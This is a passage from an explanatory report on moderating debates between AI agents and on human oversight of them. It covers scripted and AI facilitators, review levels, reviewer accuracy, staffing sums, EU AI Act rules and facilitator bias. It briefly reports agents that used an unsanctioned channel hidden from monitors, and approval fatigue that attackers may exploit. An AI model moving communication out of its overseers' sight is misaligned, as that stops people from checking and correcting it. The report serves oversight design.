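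A panel made of copies of one model resembles these like-minded groups, because its members start with the same leanings. Facilitation may therefore help such a panel more than a mixed one, though this is inferred from evidence about people. We also can't tell from the Finnish experiment whether the rules or the moderator made the difference. Rules take only a few lines of instructions, so an operator could test them alone before adding a moderator.

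### The Stanford platform

The automated moderator in the 2021 climate poll was a script with some AI components. Gelauff, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model*, describe how it runs a video discussion for 5 to 12 people:

1. The platform introduces an agenda item and displays arguments for and against each proposal.
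2. Anyone who wants to speak joins a visible queue. Each speaker has up to 45 seconds before the next person's turn.
3. If someone hasn't asked to speak for three minutes, a message appears on that person's screen. It may address the person by name, ask what an opponent would say, or mention the listed argument that the group seems to have discussed least.
4. Any participant can propose moving on. The next item begins if a majority agrees or the time runs out.
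5. After the last item, the group writes and ranks questions, then votes on which two to send to a panel of experts.

The platform also scores each speaker's words for offensiveness, according to Stanford HAI's *A Moderator ChatBot for Civic Discourse* (2020). If the score passes a threshold, the platform polls the listeners on whether they agree, and a majority can mute the speaker for a few minutes.

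This design needs very little judgement from the software. The participants decide whether a topic is finished or a remark is offensive, and a human team is on call for technical and behavioural problems.

Gelauff and colleagues could measure the effect of the nudges because the platform skipped some at random. People asked to speak within 30 seconds after 10.4% of 27,899 nudges, and after 6.4% of 5,222 skipped ones. It took about 25 nudges to get one extra request to speak. GPT-4 rated the resulting contributions about as highly as those that followed a skipped nudge. The first nudge worked best, with about 15% of people responding, but by the fourth, nudging people had no more effect than skipping the nudge.

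Much of this is unnecessary with agents. A program can call on each agent in turn, so the agents don't need a queue or reminders to speak. The message about a neglected argument is more useful, and a script can send it if the agenda lists the arguments in advance.

Letting the group vote to move on is riskier with agents than with people. In Becker and colleagues' debates, the agents nearly always agreed within two turns, so they would probably vote to close a topic too early. It seems safer to move on only when a fixed condition is met, such as a reply to every listed objection.

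### Scripted and human moderators compared

The 2021 climate poll shows that people can change their minds in a discussion run by an automated moderator. Compared with a control group that only took the surveys, participants changed their views significantly on 22 of the 27 questions that most divided the political parties. Republican support for climate action rose from about 35% to 55% or more on many issues.

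None of the discussion groups had a human moderator, so the poll can't show whether a person would have done better. It also doesn't isolate the moderator's effect, because the participants had briefing papers, expert panels and discussions with one another that the control group did not. *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators* (Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues, 2023) reports that a Japanese poll on the platform performed about as well as an earlier face-to-face poll with human moderators on a very similar topic. But these were separate events, and the researchers had helped to build the platform.

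A randomised trial in Finland, reported by Herne and Grönlund in *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?*, gives better evidence. It assigned 671 people to discuss drug policy and fuel prices in groups of about ten, either face to face with a human moderator, on Zoom with a human moderator, or on a platform with an automated moderator. All participants had the same kind of briefing, discussion rules and access to experts.

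In all three conditions, people learned about the issues, and their opinions moved in the same direction and became less polarised. The amount of change differed slightly between conditions, but Herne and Grönlund concluded that the type of meeting had not affected the outcome overall.

The result supports using a script for routine moderation, with some reservations. The automated moderator ran on different software from the online human moderators, so the trial compared combinations of moderator and software, not moderators alone. If the conditions were equal in size, each had only about 22 groups, too few to rule out small differences. The trial also had no unmoderated groups, so it is possible that neither kind of moderator contributed much.

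Meeting online rather than in person probably had little effect on the result. Nesta's *We tested deliberation's biggest assumption. It didn't hold up* reports a 2025 British trial in which the same core team of facilitators ran 18 workshops online and 18 in person, for 280 people. Participants enjoyed the in-person workshops slightly more (9.3 out of 10, against 8.8), but there was no detectable difference in the quality of deliberation or in how far attitudes shifted.

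Ashish Goel, who helped develop the Stanford platform, told Stanford HAI that a human moderator can read body language, knows which topics will be sensitive and can sense undercurrents in the room. Agents have no body language, so a person loses that advantage over a script. A person who knows the company would still recognise a sensitive topic that the company's documents don't mention.

### AI facilitators of human groups

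A language model can respond to what people say in ways that a simple script cannot. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 1,475 people in 281 groups to test whether this helps. Each group of five had ten minutes of text chat to choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event. The full set of 30 facts favoured one city, Eldoron, but the subset each member saw favoured another, Myloria, so the group could discover the better choice only by pooling what its members knew.

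Some groups had no help, and others saw one message at the start telling them to share what they knew. The rest had a facilitator, either a sixth person or GPT-4o. Both kinds of facilitator were told to make sure everyone spoke and to track pros and cons, and neither had any facts about the cities.

| | No help | One message | Human facilitator | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every member contributed a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
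| Group chose the best city | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |
| Best city led on the facts mentioned | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |

Groups with GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more facts than groups with no help and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. The differences in how often groups chose the best city were not statistically significant.

The last row shows how often groups would have chosen Eldoron, the best city, by adding up the positive and negative facts their members mentioned. In every condition, they would have chosen it far more often than they did. This method has an advantage because Alsobay and colleagues used the same scoring to define the best city. Even so, many groups had the facts they needed and did not use them, so a facilitator who only encourages sharing leaves much of the problem unsolved.

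GPT-4o's messages averaged 79 words, compared with nine for the human facilitators. Over ten minutes, the model wrote roughly 550 words and a person roughly 80. GPT-4o addressed someone by name in 68% of its messages, against 25% for the human facilitators, which may explain why more people contributed. Participants rated GPT-4o better at drawing out and summarising information, but also 0.4 points more distracting on a five-point scale. Some said it interrupted the flow or made them feel singled out.

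The human facilitators were online workers, so the experiment doesn't show how GPT-4o compares with a professional. Singling out an agent presumably isn't a problem, but long messages still would be, because they fill the transcript and contain more wording that an agent could take as a hint.

An AI facilitator can also learn to say less. Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, started with 432 conversations between groups of three people. An AI facilitator had guided each one, using instructions that the researchers had written for the task. A second facilitator then built its own rulebook in a repeated cycle:

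- A model read a batch of conversations, along with the participants' feedback and the results, and drew lessons from them.
- Another model turned the lessons into new or revised rules.
- A judge model compared what the facilitator would do under the new and old rulebooks at the same point in a conversation, without knowing which was which.
- The system credited or blamed the rules behind each choice and removed those that were consistently harmful or unused.

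The final rulebook had 53 rules. Many of the most successful were about restraint, such as staying silent during a rapid exchange or just after one participant had asked another a question. This fits the earlier evidence that language models intervene too readily. The judge preferred the new facilitator's choices to the original's 61.4% of the time, counting each tie as half a win.

In 462 new conversations, the self-taught facilitator spoke 24.7% less often and used 29% fewer words. Participants reported less friction (1.42 on a five-point scale, down from 1.60) but did not rate the facilitator more highly. All the task results were slightly lower, but none changed significantly. For example, 76.8% of groups in a negotiation task reached a valid division of the money, compared with 84.6% before. Liu and colleagues compared two separate studies rather than assigning people at random, so the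 groups may have differed in other ways.

The rulebook also no longer included some fixed constraints from the original instructions, such as a ten-minute limit and a requirement to divide the money into whole numbers. Their omission might explain part of the fall in valid divisions, though the fall could also be due to chance. Either way, a program can enforce such constraints without relying on a model to retain them.

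### When the moderator shares the agents' blind spots

There is less evidence on AI moderators of AI agents. In *The Social Laboratory* (2025), a moderator instructed to build consensus brought debates involving two contrarian agents closer to agreement than a neutral moderator did. The moderator's instructions therefore matter, but agreement is the wrong goal when all the agents may be wrong about a factual question.

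A moderator running on the same model as the agents is likely to miss the same errors they do. It may also have its own biases. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* notes that AI judges can favour longer answers, prefer answers in certain positions and defer to others' views.

A moderator's overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. Suppose the agents reach a wrong consensus on 15 of 100 questions, and the moderator, working alone, answers 85 of the 100 correctly. If its mistakes are unrelated to theirs, it will be right on about 13 of the 15. If it makes the same mistakes, it will be right on none of them, though its overall score is still 85. An operator should therefore test a moderator on questions that the agents got wrong.

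One reply to the objection is that a moderator doesn't need to know the answer. GPT-4o had no facts about the cities in Alsobay and colleagues' experiment, yet it got more people to contribute. A model can also detect that nobody has answered B without determining whether B is right. This works for simple process tasks, but not when the moderator has to decide which objections matter. A model that treats written notice as a formality may leave B's point out of its summary for the same reason A and C ignored it.

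Using a different model for the moderator should help, but the earlier evidence on mixed panels suggests this will remove only some of the shared errors. Training the moderator may also help. In an example from *Meta-Moderator*, one agent argued that none of the options in a multiple-choice question matched perfectly and then chose C. The untrained moderator failed on this question, while the trained one ended the debate before that argument could dominate and correctly chose B. This suggests that moderating is partly a separate skill from answering questions, though a single example doesn't show that training removes blind spots.

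A script avoids the model's blind spots but has those of the person who wrote it. If nobody wrote a rule about missing documents, the script will never request them. Its advantage is that people can read and correct its rules. Liu and colleagues' rulebook keeps some of this advantage because the facilitator records which rules it used for each decision.

### A division of labour

The table suggests which tasks to give a person, a script or an AI moderator in an exchange between agents. Much of it is inference, because few of these experiments compared different kinds of facilitator for agents.

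| Task | Who should do it | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run turns, limit rounds and save answers | Script | Standard practice in AI debates; inference from the trials with people |
| Catch empty replies and check quotations | Script | Technical faults in AI debates |
| Close an agenda item | Script, using a fixed condition | Inference from how quickly agents agree |
| List the facts mentioned and match replies to objections | Model, with the list kept outside the debate | Inference from human groups and from the facts agents drop |
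| Word a process question | Model, within a strict length limit | Inference from human groups |
| Change the question | Person | The misread ransomware question, plus judgement |
| Make value judgements | Person | Mainly principle |
| Approve irreversible acts | Person | Judgement; the experiments did not test this |

In the contract debate, the agents could number their objections and state which one each reply addresses. A script would then detect that B's objection has no reply. A model could check whether A had answered it without citing its number, and if not, the script would send a standard message asking for a reply. This stage doesn't need a person. The untrained human facilitators in Alsobay and colleagues' experiment did not significantly increase the number of facts shared, so putting a person in charge of routine prompts may achieve little.

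A person is needed to change the question because the agents can only work with the one they have. Suppose they report that the company may cancel only if it gives notice within two days. The useful question may now be whether to send that notice or negotiate a later delivery. A model can point this out and suggest new wording, but the company has to say what it is trying to achieve.

Value judgements are similar. The agents can estimate the cost of losing the supplier's goodwill, but they can't decide how much the company should care if cancelling bankrupts the supplier. Someone who can be held responsible for that decision should make it, even if a model would give a more consistent answer. Better models would not change this, because the argument is about responsibility.

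Irreversible acts also need a person for a practical reason, because rewinding can't undo them. At the checkpoint before a cancellation notice goes out, a script should hold it until a named person approves it. This block should be in the program rather than in the moderator's instructions, because a model can overlook an instruction, and the instruction can be lost if the rulebook is rewritten automatically.

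## Deciding how much human attention the system needs

One contract debate is easy to supervise if a person has to approve every cancellation notice. A company that runs 200 such debates a day has to decide which ones a person reads, at what point and how closely. Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, argue that human involvement can't be continuous, because that would eliminate the savings that justified the automation. They would call a person in when the stakes are high, the model's confidence is low, the case is unlike earlier ones or a regulation requires it.

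### Four levels of oversight

| Level | What a person can catch | What a person will probably miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval of each step | One bad act before it happens, such as sending a notice | A mistake spread over steps that each look fine |
| Review at set points | An early misreading, a dropped objection, a missing document | Harm done between the points |
| Monitoring with power to interrupt | Sudden, visible trouble, such as agents going in circles | Quiet failures, and much else if the agents write faster than the person reads |
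| Review of samples afterwards | How often the system fails, and in what ways | Most individual failures, and the chance to prevent any of them |

Approving each step may not be the safest level of oversight, because the person sees only one step at a time. The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities, cites a warning that incidents may come from the order and combination of an agent's actions rather than from any single action. The report concludes that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026).

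Reviews at set points have better evidence behind them. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced the original error in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The typical error entered 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. A person reading the record partway through could often have found this evidence. However, a language model did the tracing, and the study covered only failed runs, so successful runs may contain just as much suspicious-looking evidence.

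In the same study, rewinding the agents to the point before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again. A reviewer who rewinds an exchange will therefore often also need to change something, such as the question or the instructions.

How well people can monitor agents depends on how much they can take in. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications*, considers groups of agents that advise nuclear power plant operators. If the agents produce more than people can inspect, people end up monitoring poorly rather than supervising. Some failures are also silent, such as when a tool times out, a summary leaves out a disagreement, or an agent stops responding and everyone takes its silence for agreement. Hildebrandt proposes that agents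 say explicitly when they have nothing to add, and that operators get summaries to help them catch up. Hildebrandt doesn't test this design experimentally, but both measures would be easy to add. For the contract debate, a useful summary would list each agent's position, the unanswered objections, and which documents the agents did and didn't check.

A monitor also sees only the channel that the operator has provided, and agents may use others. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had used an unsanctioned channel (Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026).

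Reading a sample of finished exchanges can't prevent failures in them, but it can reveal what the other levels miss. A reviewer who reads 60 randomly chosen exchanges and finds no failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%. Rare but serious failures need another safeguard, because a failure that happens once in 500 exchanges would be absent from 89% of such samples.

### How long deployed agents run alone

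*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey, run between July and October 2025, of people who build AI agents. Of 306 valid responses, 86 concerned systems in use or on trial with real users, and 68% of these systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. If each message counts as a step, three agents sending one message per round take nine steps in three rounds, so a three-round debate with a human check at the end would fit this pattern.

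In interviews, teams said they deliberately kept runs short, giving up some capability for more control. Among the surveyed systems, 66% allowed response times of minutes or longer, which often leaves time for a person to review an answer before anyone uses it.

The survey describes habits and doesn't show that ten steps is a good limit. The respondents came largely from the researchers' networks, and agents have become much more capable since. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates.

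### Equal accuracy, unequal review

How much human review a system needs depends on how many mistakes it makes and how well it can tell which of its answers are wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested each of 16 AI systems on 750 medical audit questions, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence. A rule accepted verdicts above a confidence threshold and sent the rest to a person. The researchers set each system's threshold on half the cases, then used the other half to check that the person and the system together would be right at least 76% of the time.

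Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the first half of the cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To qualify at the 76% target, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to a person and Sonnet 5 had to send 29.6%, a difference of 19 reviews a day at 200 cases a day. Sonnet 5 needed fewer reviews because its confidence was a better guide to whether its verdict was correct. In pairs of one correct and one incorrect verdict, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the correct one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4.

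The reliability of the whole arrangement is an average of two accuracies:

*R* = (1 − *q*)*s* + *qa*

Here *q* is the share of cases that a person reviews, *s* is the system's accuracy on the cases it keeps, and *a* is the reviewer's accuracy. For Sonnet 5, *q* was 0.296 and *s* works out to about 0.84. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that *a* was 0.9, which gives a reliability of about 86%.

That is well above the 76% target, partly because they built in a safety margin and partly because each system offered only a limited choice of thresholds. A comparison at a single target is therefore noisy. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the same accuracy as MiniMax-M3 and more informative confidence, yet it needed human review of 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax-M3, because its nearest usable threshold overshot the target by more. Gemini-3.1-Pro reported only five confidence levels, and the only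 workable threshold sent every case to a person. An operator whose agents always report 95% confidence would have the same problem.

The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that reviewers are 90% accurate, because no person actually reviewed the cases. Under that assumption, no system could get above 90%, and every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to a person to reach a target of 85%. Sonnet 5 still qualifies for the 76% target until reviewer accuracy falls below 67.7%, but GPT-5.4 stops qualifying at 80.5%.

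### What reviewers miss

An experiment with 36 people suggests that 90% is too high. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), each participant completed six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions stated that the checks covered only basic functions.

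Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers whether they are sure is nearly useless as a safeguard. Asking how thoroughly they checked works a little better, but only when each reviewer's rating is compared with their own usual rating. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

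Vigilance also faded quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is very uncertain, but the decline matches what regular AI users told the researchers in earlier interviews. One participant described checking the system's work at first, then leaving it alone once it seemed to be doing well.

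Repeated approval requests have a similar effect. According to Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have identified "approval fatigue" as a weakness, in which people get used to confirmation prompts and accept them without looking. They also cite a prediction in a Google DeepMind paper that attackers will exploit this. However, Anthropic's measurements of its own products suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, so some of the apparent decline in attention may be people learning where to direct it.

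Applying the 39% to the medical audits gives a rough estimate of reviewers' accuracy there. On the published figures, Sonnet 5 was already right in about 46% of the cases it sent for review, and GPT-5.4 in about 64%. If reviewers left all the correct verdicts alone and fixed 39% of the wrong ones, they would be right in about 67% of Sonnet 5's cases and 78% of GPT-5.4's, and both systems would narrowly fail to qualify. Clinicians reading patient records may do much better than programmers reading code, but an operator should measure reviewers' accuracy before relying on it.

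Participants in the experiment readily recognised faulty code when the checks failed and a comment explained why, so an alarm that describes the suspected problem is probably more useful than a bare request for review. They also resolved 51% of silent defects in the second half of the session, up from 28% in the first, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. Practice may explain some of that improvement, but showing reviewers what they missed takes little effort.

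### The staffing sum

Suppose the company's agents hold 200 exchanges a day and 10% go wrong, which makes 20 failures. Suppose also that an alarm catches 70% of these, or 14, and the other six never reach a person. The alarm could be any of the warning signs described earlier, or the conformal rule for escalating a case. If 40% of its alarms are correct, it raises 14 / 0.4 = 35 alarms a day, of which 21 are false. Reviewing all 35 at ten minutes each takes 350 minutes, or nearly six hours.

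In general, the daily review time in hours is:

*N* × *f* × *c* × *t* / (60 × *p*)

*N* is the number of exchanges, *f* the share that fail, *c* the share of failures that the alarm catches, *t* the minutes per review and *p* the share of alarms that are correct.

Ten minutes is a plausible allowance for a review. Participants in the coding experiment spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The longer time includes fixing the code, so the difference doesn't prove that haste caused the misses. Still, a manager who halves the review time to save three hours a day may get approvals without proper review.

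| Situation | Reviews a day | Review time | Failures that no one reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 35 | 5 h 50 min | 6 |
| Same catch rate, 70% of alarms correct | 20 | 3 h 20 min | 6 |
| Alarm catches 90%, 20% of alarms correct | 90 | 15 h | 2 |
| Half as many failures, same alarm | 29 | 4 h 50 min | 3 |
| A person reads everything | 200 | 33 h 20 min | 0 |

Halving the agents' failure rate cuts the reviewer's workload by only a sixth, because the alarm still goes off for about 12% of the good exchanges, and there are now slightly more of those. The share of alarms that are correct drops from 40% to 24%. This makes the reviewer's job duller, and the coding experiment suggests that attention slips when work is dull.

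The stakes determine how many exchanges without an alarm reviewers should read. In the starting case, the company spends 25 minutes of attention for each failure that reaches a reviewer (350/14). Reading the 165 exchanges without an alarm would take another 27.5 hours and turn up six more failures, at about four and a half hours each. That is worth doing only where catching a failure is worth more than four and a half hours of a reviewer's time. Catching a clumsy internal summary isn't worth that much, but catching the wrongful cancellation of an important supplier's order probably is.

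If 20 of the 200 exchanges end in something irreversible, a person can read all 20 and rely on the alarm for the rest. The alarm would already have flagged three or four of the 20, so reading the others adds about 2 hours 45 minutes and brings the total to around eight and a half hours. That is more than one person can do attentively in a day, so the company needs either a second reviewer or fewer exchanges that can end in an irreversible act.

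These costs assume that reviewers notice every failure in what they read. If they notice half, each failure caught costs twice as much, and 13 of the 20 daily failures in the starting case get through instead of six.

The company also has to check its figures. Reviewing alarms will reveal the false ones, but not how many failures the alarm misses. To estimate that number, reviewers can read ten randomly chosen exchanges a day that raised no alarm, which takes another 100 minutes. Over 20 working days, they should find about seven failures if the alarm catches 70%, as the company assumed. Finding 20 would mean the alarm is much worse than the company thought.

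### Disagreements about where people should look

The Singapore Consensus companion report would match human involvement to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action, and give more freedom to agents that prove reliable. The report cites a Singapore government framework that asks for human approval at set checkpoints, triggered by high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour or limits set by the user. Bengio and colleagues also want people to be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent at any point, through controls that the agent can't tamper with.

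This is close to the mixed policy above, and sorting actions by reversibility is sensible because an operator can do it before anything goes wrong. Giving agents more freedom based on their record is harder to get right. Cheng and Cheng suggest that actions may be safe to automate if people have repeatedly approved similar ones. But a reviewer who approves everything without reading it leaves the same log. Careful checks of random samples would be much better grounds for relaxing oversight than a long run of approvals.

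*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that overseeing AI agents wears away the abilities that oversight requires. People who mostly approve an agent's work get less practice at judging it and lose track of what it is doing, so they are least prepared when they most need to step in. The argument goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described this "irony of automation" in 1983. The 2026 paper also warns of a feedback loop, in which developers train new models on the responses of people who have stopped checking carefully.

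Mitchell and colleagues want to keep human oversight. They ask developers to add pauses at important points and displays that help people catch up on what has happened. They ask employers to rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and keep their professional skills in use. Much of the paper's evidence comes from other kinds of automation and from people's own accounts, so the speed of any decline among people who supervise agents is still uncertain. The remedies also take time, which the staffing estimate has to include.

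According to the paper, people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before making their own. To counter this bias, the reviewer in the contract case could read the notice clause and write down yes, no or "cannot tell" before opening the agents' answer. Doing this for all 35 alarms would be too slow, but it would be reasonable for cases that end in a cancellation.

Others would have AI do more of the monitoring. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework, which the Singapore report describes, runs extra agents to monitor the main one, so that people don't have to rely on the main agent's account of itself. Wang and colleagues' study of failed runs gives this idea some support. They thought that independent judges reading the evidence the agents had ignored, along with fixed task requirements and fresh checks of the facts, could have addressed most of the failures. But they did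 not test such judges, and the existing safeguards performed badly. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error.

People also need to check any AI that helps them oversee the agents. Bengio and colleagues warn that leading developers increasingly use AI to supervise AI internally, and that people may struggle to verify the resulting system. A supervising model may share the agents' blind spots, as a moderator can. The staffing estimate still depends on such help, because without an alarm the company would need 33 hours of reading a day. As a compromise, the company could use a model to flag urgent exchanges and a script to choose the random sample, so that the model can't influence which of its misses a person sees.

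### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to interpret the output, watch for anomalies and stay alert to the tendency to over-rely on the output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse it, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

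As of December 2026, this duty does not yet apply. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed it and, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), took effect on 27 July, just before the deadline. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields covered.
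- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI built into products that already fall under EU safety rules.

A group of agents that ranks job applicants would probably be high-risk, while one that advises a company on a late delivery probably would not. A company using agents to rank applicants has about a year to prepare and little official detail to work from. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

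Article 14 sets out what overseers must be able to do, but it doesn't set a share of cases to review or a maximum workload. A system with a stop button and a trained reviewer might therefore satisfy much of the wording even if the reviewer has 90 alarms to clear in one shift. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that governance frameworks in general list the overseer's tasks but barely address whether a person can realistically perform them at every decision.

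## Testing whether the facilitator helps or steers the result

A reviewer who has plenty of time and can stop the exchange can still push a group towards the wrong answer, and so can a script or an AI moderator. Experiments on people show that small interventions can shift a decision, and that participants' satisfaction and agreement do not prove that the facilitator helped. With agents, an operator can test an intervention's effect by running the same exchange with and without it.

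### Three short speeches from a moderator

Students in a politics course at Yale University voted on their own coursework in 2007. One vote was between writing three short papers and writing one short paper and one long one. The 107 students first talked for 15 minutes in 24 small groups, each with a graduate student as moderator, and then voted by secret ballot. The result bound the whole class. Nobody told the students they were in an experiment.

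In *Who Moderates the Moderators*, Spada and Vreeland (2013) randomly assigned what each moderator would say. Some moderators stayed neutral. Others read out three short arguments for one of the options, at the start, middle and end of the discussion, and nodded or shook their heads while students spoke. None of the moderators graded the students in their group.

With neutral moderators, 83% of students voted for the three short papers. Moderators who argued for the short papers raised that share by about 14 percentage points, but this effect is statistically weak, partly because so many students already preferred the short papers. Moderators who argued for the long paper lowered the share by about 20 points. In a second vote, on exams, moderators who argued for the unpopular option also lowered the favourite's share by about 20 points.

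An earlier version of the study, *Participatory Decision Making* (Spada and Vreeland, 2010), combines the two votes and compares each student's vote with the preference the student stated beforehand.

| What the moderator did | Students who changed |
| --- | --- |
| Argued for the student's existing preference | 0 of 58 |
| Stayed neutral | 15 of 90 (17%) |
| Argued for an option the student had not chosen | 25 of 66 (38%) |

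These counts exaggerate the effect somewhat because a student who began undecided and then picked a side counted as having changed. The neutral row includes eight such students among its 15, while the top row couldn't include any. Without the undecided students, 7 of 82 (9%) changed with a neutral moderator, and at least 16 of 57 (28%) changed when the moderator argued for the other option. The statistical tests also treat students as independent, although everyone in a group heard the same moderator. Even so, votes moved in whichever direction the moderators argued, which is hard to explain by chance.

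The moderators who had arguments to read said the script paralysed them and limited their influence. A facilitator's own impression of having had little effect is therefore poor evidence.

Rules of procedure may also have changed votes. In some groups, no one could speak twice until everyone had had a chance to speak. This rule raised support for the less popular option by about 17 points in the first vote, whatever position the moderator took, but had no detectable effect in the second.

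The moderators argued openly, and Spada and Vreeland don't report whether students noticed the moderators' influence. The students could not see that another group was hearing the opposite case. Only the comparison between groups showed how much the moderators had affected them.

### False figures in a Delphi panel

A facilitator who never expresses an opinion can still steer a group by misreporting what its members think. Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer describe a test of this on a Delphi panel in a chapter of Linstone and Turoff's *The Delphi Method* (1975). The panel rated nine goals for an imaginary transport project over four rounds, and normally saw the true spread and average of its ratings after each round. After the first round, the organisers falsified the results for the goal of keeping construction and operating costs low, which they chose because the panel already seemed to agree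 about it.

In the second round, some panellists moved their ratings towards the false average. The organisers then showed the panel its real second-round ratings, and by the third round the ratings were close to where they had started, though slightly lower. Scheibe and colleagues read this small drop as a lasting effect of the false figures, but no comparison panel received honest feedback throughout, so it could be ordinary drift. The temporary shift is more convincing evidence that the false figures influenced the panel. Later experiments found that false statistics also move answers to questions of fact, and that extra rounds strengthen the effect.

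Agents can be deceived without anyone intending it. A model that summarises a round may write that "most agents" favour cancelling when only one of three does. A script can prevent this particular error by calculating every figure from the saved answers and inserting it into the summary.

### An AI facilitator that people preferred

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments at Google DeepMind in which 879 participants helped divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. Participants worked in groups of three and considered three charities per round. Each person divided the budget alone, discussed it with the others by text for five minutes, then divided it again. Groups that agreed more had more influence over the final payout.

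The larger experiment had 675 participants in 225 groups. Every group had one round with no facilitator, one with a facilitator that summarised the discussion, and one with a facilitator that checked the discussion for a set list of problems, such as agreement without reasons. Both facilitators ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the order of the rounds was random.

| | No facilitator | Summariser | Problem-spotter |
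| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction with the outcome (out of 5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Felt heard (out of 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Messages from participants | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality in messages per person (variance) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| Change in one charity's share (percentage points) | – | −3.8 | −5.5 |

The charity in the last row is the Global Fund for Women. Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, but the typical group already scored 100 out of 100 after its discussion, so there was little room for improvement.

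At the end, participants still tended to prefer the rounds with a facilitator. Many said the facilitator had made the discussion more inclusive, but people did not feel more heard in those rounds, and participation was no more equal. Participants also judged the same facilitators differently in the ratings after each round than in the choice at the end, so measured satisfaction depends on how and when participants are asked.

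In the transcripts, the facilitators kept restating splits that participants had proposed, including unusual ones. This may have shifted the money by making one person's suggestion the group's starting point. Restating a point is one of the gentler interventions described earlier, and nobody had told these facilitators to favour a charity.

Parisi and colleagues call the analysis of individual charities exploratory. With nine charities and two facilitators, there were 18 possible shifts to examine, and some would look large by chance. The two in the table (*p* < 0.001) would remain significant after correcting for this. But group members usually ended up agreeing, so if the test counted each person separately, it overstated the certainty. The question also had no correct answer, so the experiment shows that the facilitators changed the result, but not that they made it worse.

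### Satisfaction, agreement and correctness

An operator should measure satisfaction, agreement and correctness separately, because any of them can change without the others. In the charity study, people preferred having a facilitator even though agreement did not rise significantly. In Batra and colleagues' debates, agreement rose sharply but accuracy hardly changed. When the participants are AI agents, the satisfaction worth measuring is that of the people who read the transcripts, and a tidy summary may please a manager even if the answer is wrong.

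The history of Delphi shows how easily people can mistake agreement for correctness. In the classic procedure, the organisers repeat the rounds for as long as answers keep moving towards consensus. Yet OBrien (1978) reviewed the evidence in *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* and found that the method's validity was still unestablished after 25 years of use. Rowe and Wright's later comparisons were more favourable, but they had to measure accuracy to show this.

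When a question has no correct answer, the operator should record which options gained and which lost. An overall agreement score would not have shown what happened to the Global Fund for Women.

The quality of the discussion is also worth measuring. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, whose scores for engagement and domination appeared earlier, assess the process and the outcome separately. When there is no correct answer, their criteria for the outcome include whether it would survive if one agent changed its position, and whether it systematically disadvantages some agents. Part of their evidence for the process scores is that people prefer the debates that score well. That evidence is weak given the charity study, and the link they found between the process scores and correct answers on exam questions is more persuasive.

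### The replay test

None of these experiments could show what the same group would have decided without the facilitator, so Spada and Vreeland had to compare different students. An operator of agents can compare an exchange with itself:

1. **Collect questions with known answers.** They should resemble the real work, such as old contract disputes whose outcomes the company knows.
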